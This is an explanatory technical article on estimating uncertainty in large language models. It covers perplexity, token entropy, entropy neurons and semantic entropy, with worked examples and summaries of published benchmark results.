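# Entropy and chain-of-embedding methods for estimating uncertainty in large language models

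## What an uncertainty score is and how it is tested

Uncertainty quantification for large language models means giving each answer a score that tracks how likely the answer is to be wrong. These models write fluent text whether or not it is true, and readers often cannot tell which from the text alone. With a usable score, a system can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person, and return the rest.

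The scores that take the least computation use probabilities that the model already calculates as it writes. These scores are somewhat useful, but they often indicate confidence in wrong answers, so researchers have tried other signals. Entropy methods measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Trajectory methods track how some quantity, most often the model's internal state, changes as the model produces an answer. The best-known trajectory method is chain-of-embedding, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024).

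Some researchers report uncertainty and others report confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an uncertainty score U(x) for a question x and a confidence score C(x, y) for a particular answer y to that question. The difference hardly matters for testing, because reversing a ranking by uncertainty gives a ranking by confidence.

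### From prompt to token

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of typically some thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the work of layer ℓ on one token as an addition:

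$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta h_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(\ell)}$$

The vector $h^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Each layer adds to the vector, so a hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A model with L layers has L + 1 hidden states for each token, including the starting vector.

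After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix. The result is one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. With either method, the chosen token is added to the text and the model repeats the computation for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

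### Maximum softmax probability and perplexity

On a multiple-choice question, maximum softmax probability is the probability of the option the model picks. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, apply the softmax only to the logits of the option letters and take the largest result. For a longer answer of T tokens, Wang and colleagues take the largest probability at each position and average:

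$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \, p_{t,i}$$

Perplexity starts from the probability of each token that the model actually produced, $y_t$, given the prompt x and the answer so far:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity has a minimum of 1, reached when every token has probability 1, and higher perplexity means less confidence. Wang and colleagues omit the exponential, which changes the values but not their order. Greedy decoding always produces the most probable token, so perplexity and the maximum-probability score summarise the same probabilities, but perplexity penalises a single improbable token more heavily.

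A fluent wrong answer can score well on both average maximum probability and perplexity. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, writes a ten-token sentence that names Sydney. Nine of the tokens are grammar and repetition of the question, each with probability 0.99, and "Sydney" has probability 0.40. The average maximum probability is 0.93 and the perplexity is 1.11. If "Sydney" had probability 0.90 instead, the figures would be 0.98 and 1.02. Both measures barely change, even though the probability of the only token that matters differs by 0.50.

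A model may also assign a high probability to the wrong word, because it learns its probabilities by predicting text and common mistakes appear often in text. Wang and colleagues add that the usual training objective leads models to overestimate the probability of almost any sequence, including ill-formed ones. A high token probability is evidence about what text tends to come next, and it is evidence about the world only to the extent that the text reflects the world.

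### Scoring the scores

The true uncertainty of an answer isn't known, so, as Liang and colleagues point out, a tester has to check the score against something that is. Most testers use correctness. This requires questions with reference answers, a rule for marking the model's answers right or wrong, and a measure of how well the score tracks those marks. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used six question sets, ranging from school arithmetic to reading comprehension, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Marking rules also produce errors, which can favour one uncertainty score over another.

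The most common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score with no information gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Some papers report AUROC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

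The curve in the name is drawn by accepting every answer that scores at or above a threshold, then lowering the threshold. As it falls, more correct answers are accepted, and so are more wrong ones. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of wrong answers accepted at the point on the curve where 95% of the correct answers are accepted. Lower is better, and a score with no information gets about 95%. In the example of four answers, accepting both correct ones requires lowering the threshold to 0.6. That also accepts the wrong answer at 0.7, which is one of the two wrong answers, so the FPR95 is 50%.

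The two simple scores perform poorly on these measures. Wang and colleagues ran them as baselines on seven open models from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over the models, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics, 0.59 on reading comprehension and 0.55 on both reasoning and factual knowledge. Maximum softmax probability was within 0.005 of perplexity in all four areas. The FPR95 of perplexity on mathematics was 81%, so a filter that kept 95% of the right answers would have stopped only about a fifth of the wrong ones. These figures come from researchers proposing a competing method, and perplexity has scored higher in other tests. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.71 for perplexity on trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

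AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, fits the case where a system may decline to answer. Sort n answers from most to least confident. For each k from 1 to n, keep the top k and compute the share of them that is wrong, R(k/n). AURC is the average of these error rates:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The four answers, from most to least confident, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The error rates for the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.33. If the two correct answers had ranked first, the average would have been 0.21, the lowest possible when two of four answers are wrong.

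That floor is the main reason AURC is easy to misread. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right to wrong answers, but AURC does, so a more accurate model gets a better (lower) AURC from an equally good ranking. When Ou and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer school arithmetic problems without writing out any working, fourteen of the sixteen scores they tried had an AURC above 0.97, mostly because the model got nearly every answer wrong. AURC can therefore compare scores on the same answers, but it is a poor guide across models or question sets.

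### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, FPR95 and AURC depend only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration concerns their values. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error. The tester groups answers with similar scores, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps. Figures from different papers may not be comparable because the grouping varies. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size, while *Pinocchio* (2026), which trains a separate model to score other models' answers, uses fifteen score bands of equal width.

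A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing between answers. In the simplest case, given by Eusebi and colleagues, a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.7. The calibration error is zero, but every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score gives no basis for withholding one answer before another. A poorly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking answers. Dividing the four scores of the worked example by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.75, though the scores now give each answer at most a 10% chance of being right.

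Real scores can also do well on AUROC and poorly on calibration, or the reverse. When Ou and colleagues tested sixteen scores on trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity had the third-best AUROC but the second-worst calibration error, 0.74. Eccentricity, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, had the lowest calibration error but the worst AUROC, 0.37, which is well below chance.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. With some marked examples, a tester can fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. If the curve preserves the order of the scores, the ranking does not change. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Versions trained further on human preferences appeared to lose this calibration, but dividing the logits by a suitable constant restored most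 of it on several tests. Deployed chat models have usually had further training of this kind, which may partly explain why Eusebi and colleagues, working with nine such models, describe maximum softmax probability as often miscalibrated.

### Doubt about facts and variety in wording

A model can spread its probability over several wordings of an answer without being uncertain about the answer itself. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, a model asked for the first president of the United States might begin with "Washington" or with "George Washington, the first US president". If it gives each wording half of its probability, it appears uncertain, though both name the same man. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this inflates any uncertainty estimate based on tokens.

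Statisticians have long distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself and cannot. Under this distinction, doubt about a fact is epistemic, and a free choice between two good phrasings is aleatoric. Liang and colleagues warn that the boundary depends on what counts as an output, since two phrasings are different strings but a single answer.

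Eusebi and colleagues avoid variation in wording by testing only on four-option questions, where the answer is a single letter. This isolates uncertainty about facts but provides little evidence about free text, which is most of what people ask models to write. The alternative is to let the model write freely and then group its answers by meaning.

### What each method needs

Methods differ in how much computation, labeled data and access to the model they need. Some score a single answer from a single run, while others sample several answers to the same question and so take several times as much computation. Some train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, on examples marked right or wrong, and depend on new questions resembling those examples. Others need no marked examples. Some methods need only the text of the answers, while others also need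 the token probabilities or the hidden states.

| Score | Answers per question | Marked examples | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, perplexity | one | none | token probabilities |
| Token entropy (spread of the next-token distribution) | one | none | all next-token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy (spread over meanings) | several | none | answer texts, often with their probabilities |
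| EigenScore (spread of hidden states across answers) | several | none | hidden states |
| Chain-of-embedding | one | none | hidden states |
| Probe for correctness | usually one | needed | hidden states or other activations |

Semantic entropy has a further cost, a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same.

Access to the model often determines the choice of method. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot access, as the most common type in production. Only the developers of such models can use hidden-state methods on them.

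Hidden states can still be useful because they contain information that the token probabilities lack. The model computes these probabilities from the last hidden state, and the conversion discards some information, such as the vector's length. To estimate how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on marked trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With features of the sampled answers and the token probabilities, the AUROC was 0.884. Adding features of the hidden states raised it modestly to 0.908, though this required marked answers for training.

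## Token entropy compared with token probability

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that a model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the tokens that the model could have written instead. It is the Shannon entropy of the whole next-token distribution at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and is highest when every token is equally probable, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the maximum is about 10.8 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The usual score for a whole answer is the average of $H_t$ over its tokens.

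Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.6 at two different positions. At the first, one other token has the remaining 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. At the second, forty other tokens have 0.01 each, and the entropy is 2.15 nats. The top token's probability is the same at both positions, so neither maximum softmax probability nor the perplexity of a greedy answer distinguishes them.

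A good uncertainty score may not need to distinguish two positions where the top token has probability 0.6 but the remaining probability is spread differently. If only one token is right and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the top token is wrong 40% of the time at both positions, so its probability is enough to rank them. Entropy can help only where the probabilities are miscalibrated in a way that depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Whether that happens often enough to matter is an empirical question.

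### Entropy as expected surprisal

The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability, which is averaged to compute perplexity. Entropy is the expected surprisal of a token drawn from the distribution. At the position with forty rivals, the top token has a surprisal of 0.51 and each rival has 4.61. Averaging these values, weighted by probability, gives an entropy of 2.15.

The relation carries over to whole answers. At each step of sampling, the expected surprisal of the next token, given the text so far, is the entropy at that step. Adding up the steps gives

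$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\right]$$

where both expectations are over answers y that the model samples for the prompt x. The left side is the entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, estimate it by sampling several answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Summing token entropies along the same answers would estimate the same number. With per-token averages the equality is exact only if all answers have the same length.

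It also holds only if the model samples from the distribution used for scoring. Most systems let the user set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the top tokens. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) remark in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model. At temperatures below 1, the average surprisal of the sampled tokens under the original distribution is lower than that distribution's entropy. The extreme case is greedy decoding, where the surprisal is 0.51 at both positions of the example, while the entropies stay at 0.67 and 2.15.

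Surprisal also depends on which token the model samples. If the model samples one of the forty rivals, the surprisal rises to 4.61, but the entropy at that position is 2.15 whichever token it picks, because entropy is calculated from the whole distribution. Chance in sampling a token therefore doesn't affect the entropy at that position, but for the same reason entropy cannot penalize an answer for containing an improbable word.

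Even under greedy decoding, the scores often agree because most tokens leave them little room to differ. Entropy splits into two parts:

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Token entropy is the sum of two parts. The first, h(p), is the entropy of a two-way choice between the top token, with probability p, and everything else. The second is the entropy among the remaining tokens, weighted by their total probability. Only the second part adds information beyond p. With GPT-2's vocabulary, entropy can range from 0.67 to about 5.0 nats when p is 0.6, but only from 0.06 to 0.16 nats when p is 0.99. Many tokens in a fluent answer are that predictable.

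### Spread without doubt about the answer

The remaining probability is often spread over different wordings of one answer, as in the George Washington example. If three first words each have probability 1/3 and all lead to the same answer, the entropy at that position is 1.10 nats. Synonyms, alternative spellings and formatting choices, such as a line break or a bold heading, also spread probability without changing the answer. Vashurin and colleagues describe another case, in which a model could truthfully mention any of several facts next. In a biography, for example, the probability may be split between starting with a birthplace and starting with a profession, even when the model has little uncertainty about either fact.

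Entropy can be high simply because a prompt has many valid answers. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and sampled five replies to each. Every reply was valid, apart from some incomplete ones by DeepSeek-Chat, such as a roulette number without its colour. GPT-4.1's average entropy was 2.19 bits for picking a book of the Bible and 3.47 bits for throwing a dart at a map. A filter that treated high entropy as a sign of error would have withheld valid replies.

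The same experiment also produced the opposite mismatch, with entropy far too low for the real odds. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, but GPT-4.1's entropy on the coin flip was 0.0002 bits, and it replied "heads" every time. Asking for a fair coin raised the entropy only to 0.008 bits. For a six-sided die, the correct entropy is 2.58 bits, but the model's was 0.28, and it always rolled a 4. The services return only the twenty most probable tokens, which makes the measured entropies slightly too low, but not by enough to explain these gaps. Low entropy here means that the model favors one reply regardless of the real odds.

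### What averaging hides

Averaging dilutes doubt about a single word, as the Sydney example showed for perplexity. It can also rank answers in the wrong order. Take two ten-token answers in which nine tokens each have an entropy of 0.05. In the first answer, the remaining token names a city, and the model splits its probability almost evenly between two cities, for an entropy of 0.67. In the second, the remaining token is an opening word with three equally likely, equally suitable options, for an entropy of 1.10. The averages are 0.11 and 0.15, so the first answer ranks as more certain even though the model is unsure which city is correct. In a fifty-token answer, the same doubt about the city would raise the average only from 0.05 to 0.06.

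Taking the maximum instead of the average prevents the dilution, but it still ranks these two answers in the wrong order, because the score comes from the token where the wording could vary most. A better method would have to identify the tokens that state the answer. TokenSAR, one of the methods in LM-Polygraph, weights each token's surprisal by how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is removed. It did no better than perplexity in Vashurin and colleagues' question-answering tests.

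The same benchmark includes claim-conditioned probability, which takes the most probable alternative tokens at each position and has a second model judge whether each one preserves the claim's meaning, contradicts it or is unrelated. The score is the share of probability on tokens that preserve the meaning, excluding unrelated alternatives, so synonyms don't add to the uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues tested it on biographies that four small models wrote in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese, with GPT-4 marking each claim as supported or not. Its AUROC for spotting unsupported claims ranged from 0.61 to 0.74 across the five combinations of model and language. The maximum token entropy within a claim, which counts all the alternatives regardless of meaning, reached only 0.49 to 0.64. That was barely better than perplexity, which counts none of them and reached 0.48 to 0.62. Claim-conditioned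 probability did better than both in every language.

### Tests with both scores side by side

LM-Polygraph provides the broadest direct comparison. Its main tests use two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B, on question answering, translation and summarisation. It evaluates uncertainty scores with the prediction rejection ratio. To compute the ratio, a tester discards outputs from the most to the least uncertain, tracks the average quality of those that remain, and divides the improvement over random discarding by the largest possible improvement. A perfect uncertainty score gets 1, an uninformative one gets about 0, and one that is worse than random gets a negative value. Unlike AUROC, the ratio works with graded quality marks as well as right-or-wrong labels.

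| Task | Stable LM: answer probability | Stable LM: perplexity | Stable LM: token entropy | Mistral: answer probability | Mistral: perplexity | Mistral: token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
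| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| French to English | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| German to English | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.09 | 0.02 | −0.41 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.33 |

"Answer probability" is the probability of the complete answer, with no correction for length. The translation figures use COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and the summary figures use AlignScore, a learned measure of factual consistency.

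Token entropy beats perplexity in eight of the fourteen comparisons, ties in one and loses in five. Its wins are small, at most 0.06, and include all four translation results. Two of its losses are large, including one on multiple-choice questions with Stable LM, where it scores 0.08 against perplexity's 0.41. The reason might be that the model gives some probability to tokens other than the option letters. It can hardly be variety of phrasing, since the answer is a single letter. The summaries are a weak test because their average AlignScore was only 0.03 for one model and 0.07 for the other, on a scale up to 1, so there was little difference in quality to rank.

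Perplexity and token entropy both do worse on longer outputs. When Vashurin and colleagues pooled all the tasks and sorted the outputs by length, perplexity's performance fell from 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 on those above 210, and token entropy's fell from 0.68 to 0.17. Dilution would produce such a decline, but the long outputs also come from different tasks, so length may not be the cause. They also warn that researchers often compare a new method with entropy but not with the plain probability of the answer, which is frequently harder to beat.

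Comparing scores for whole answers gives a similar result. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, generated ten answers per question with five open models and calculated an entropy from the ten probabilities. They compared it with the negative log-probability of the single most likely answer. The single-answer score had a higher AUROC in all ten comparisons on the trivia and science questions, by 0.06 to 0.19. Some of that advantage arises because the team marked only the most likely answer as right or wrong. The entropy formula is also unreliable with so few answers. As they write it, it sums −p log p over the ten answers without rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Ten answers with a probability of 0.1 each would give 2.30 nats, but ten with 0.001 each would give 0.07, even though the model is far less certain in the second case.

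### The distribution of entropies within an answer

The full set of token entropies in an answer might contain a usable signal that their average discards. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested this with six open models and four OpenAI models on eight question sets, for a total of 80 experiments, most with about 500 answers. Language models marked the answers as right or wrong. For each experiment, the team pooled the token entropies from all the right answers and, separately, from all the wrong ones, then compared the two pools with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest difference between the pools in the share of tokens at or below any given entropy value.

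The difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 experiments but small, with a median gap of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. After Villani and colleagues subtracted each pool's average entropy, the two pools differed significantly in all 80 experiments. They conclude that the shape of the distribution is informative apart from its average. The result may be weak evidence for this, because entropy cannot fall below zero and predictable tokens pile up just above it. If the two pools have slightly different averages, subtracting them moves the two piles to different places, which produces a large gap in the test. The test also assumes independent observations, but neighbouring tokens in an answer are not fully independent.

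The team turned the idea into a detector, the calibrated entropy score:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the mean and maximum token entropy of the answer, and $F_0(h)$ is the share of reference tokens with entropy at or below $h$. The reference tokens come from answers marked correct or, in a label-free version, from all answers. If an answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 80% of the reference tokens and its maximum is higher than that of 99%, its score is √(0.80 × 0.99), or about 0.89. A single highly uncertain token can therefore raise the score of an otherwise predictable answer.

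The label-free version did only slightly better than mean token entropy and perplexity. Its median AUROC over the 80 experiments was 0.653, against 0.652 for both of the others, and it was the best single-answer score in 43 experiments. Even this margin may be overstated, because the team built the reference distribution from the same answers on which it measured the AUROC, and the formula was the best of 44 combinations tried in the study.

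The study's results do not establish how entropy compares with perplexity. In the detailed results for six of the models, the two scores have AUROCs that are identical to three decimal places on all eight question sets. Five of those models used greedy decoding, under which the two scores should differ at least slightly. The most likely explanation is that the team calculated one score from the other.

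### How a model sets its own entropy

Part of a model's entropy comes from a mechanism that has little to do with the choice between particular tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which earlier researchers had noticed in GPT-2. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward layer, and it adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. Entropy neurons are in the last layer, and their output vectors are unusually large but have almost no direct effect on the logits.

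Entropy neurons act through the rescaling step just before the unembedding matrix. This step divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix maps a few directions of the hidden state, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small, to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output makes the hidden state larger, so the division shrinks its other components and brings all the logits closer together, much as a higher temperature would. For example, halving logits of 2, 1 and 0 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02 nats, but keeps the tokens in the same order.

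To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

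One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge, slightly worsening the model's correct predictions but making its confidently wrong ones less bad. Its effect is strongest on repeated text, where a model can predict the next token by copying. The team showed the model 100 tokens of web text twice in a row and, during the second copy, capped the neuron at its average activation from the first. The entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy, which links the hedging to repetition in the text.

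Stolfo and colleagues also identified "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, the output tends to be close to those frequencies when entropy is high. Some of the spread in a high-entropy distribution may therefore reflect which words are common and provide little information about the model's candidate answers.

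Entropy neurons shrink the logits, which changes both entropy and token probability, so they give entropy no advantage over token probability as a score. Their activity varies with the context, so they affect how either score ranks answers. For example, two answers whose candidate tokens are ranked in the same order can get different scores because one contains repeated text.

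## Semantic entropy: uncertainty over meanings

If a model has reliably learned a fact, repeated sampling should keep producing the same answer, and if it is guessing, the answers should vary. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested this by sampling 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and estimating the entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers:

$$H(A \mid Q) \approx \frac{1}{200}\sum_{n=1}^{200} -\log p(a_n \mid Q)$$

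Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had lower answer entropy on average when it answered trivia questions correctly. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, the AUROC of answer entropy fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote several different correct programs for the same problem. The researchers concluded that answer entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer, especially for large models.

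### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They kept the repeated sampling but computed the entropy over meanings instead of strings. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. The first two strings mean the same thing, so the two meanings have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. If the second answer had been "Rome", both entropies would be 0.94 nats.

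The best-known version of the algorithm is from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., *Nature*, 2024). It first samples ten answers to the question at temperature 1. A second model then judges which answers share a meaning by checking for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris in 1900" entails "She was born in Paris", but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups. The second model also receives the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a full statement and can't entail anything on its own.

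The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches joins that group, and an answer that matches none starts a new one. The next step gives each group $C_i$ a probability:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \bar{p}(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s \in C_j} \bar{p}(s \mid x)}$$

Here $\bar{p}(s \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which is one divided by its perplexity. Farquhar and colleagues use this in place of the full product so that long answers do not count for less, though they acknowledge that the choice has little theoretical justification. Semantic entropy is then

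$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

The discrete version needs no token probabilities. It replaces the group's probability with its share of the M sampled answers, where $n_i$ is the number of answers in the group:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question, of which six mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Rome.

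| Meaning | Answers | Share, P | −P log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Lyon | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If we counted strings instead of meanings, each answer would have a share of 0.1 and the entropy would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. The string entropy would still be 2.30 if all ten answers meant Paris, whereas the semantic entropy would be zero.

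For the likelihood-weighted version, suppose that $\bar{p}$ is 0.5 for each Paris answer, 0.3 for each Lyon answer and 0.2 for the Rome answer. The group totals are 3.0, 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to 4.1. Dividing each total by 4.1 gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, so the semantic entropy is 0.71.

Kuhn and colleagues had instead estimated semantic entropy as the plain average of $-\log P(C_i \mid x)$ over the groups. They describe this estimate as unbiased, but it gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. In their Paris example, it yields 1.20 nats instead of 0.33 once the sample contains both meanings. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by weighting each group by its probability.

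Semantic entropy still performed well in the 2023 experiments. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given. Counting the distinct meanings had an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia and 0.66 on CoQA. On the trivia questions, the model gave an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

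### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as a way to detect one kind of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, because the answers all fall into one group.

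The main tests used six chat models: LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The tests took 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences. Two of the sets normally supply a passage containing the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues left these passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy, using GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between them. They sampled one more answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against the reference answer.

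They compared semantic entropy with three other scores:

| Score | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | ten answers, with length-normalised probabilities | 0.691 |
| Supervised probe | the model's final hidden state | 0.687 |

The averages cover all 30 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well as the weighted one. The gap of 0.10 between semantic entropy and entropy over strings is the most direct evidence that grouping samples by meaning helps, since both scores are computed from the same samples.

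Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a self-check in which the prompt contains the model's sampled answers and one proposed answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to the option "True". In the *Nature* tests, the prompt also contained up to 20 labelled examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so Farquhar and colleagues expect it to become more competitive for very capable models.

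The comparison with the probe is weaker evidence because the probe, a logistic regression on a hidden state of several thousand numbers, was trained on only 400 questions per set. It did even worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

### From sentences to biographies

A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs rarely agree on all of them, so grouping whole paragraphs by meaning would not work. Regenerating one sentence at a time fails too, because the new sentence may state a different fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim back into questions. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, then scored each biography in five steps:

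1. A model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times.
4. For each question, the algorithm groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

When more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the team set the entropy to its maximum. They also relaxed the grouping rule for this task, so two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

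The biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers marked 45 as false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either an adapted P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The test was small, with only 21 biographies from one model, and P(True) gave slightly better accuracy after the most doubtful fifth of the claims were rejected. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. At 18 new answers per claim, the 150 claims required 2,700 answers, or about 130 per biography, plus the calls to write the questions and compare the answers. The researchers say most errors come from the question-writing step, because some questions do not address the claim's main point.

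### The cost of sampling and grouping

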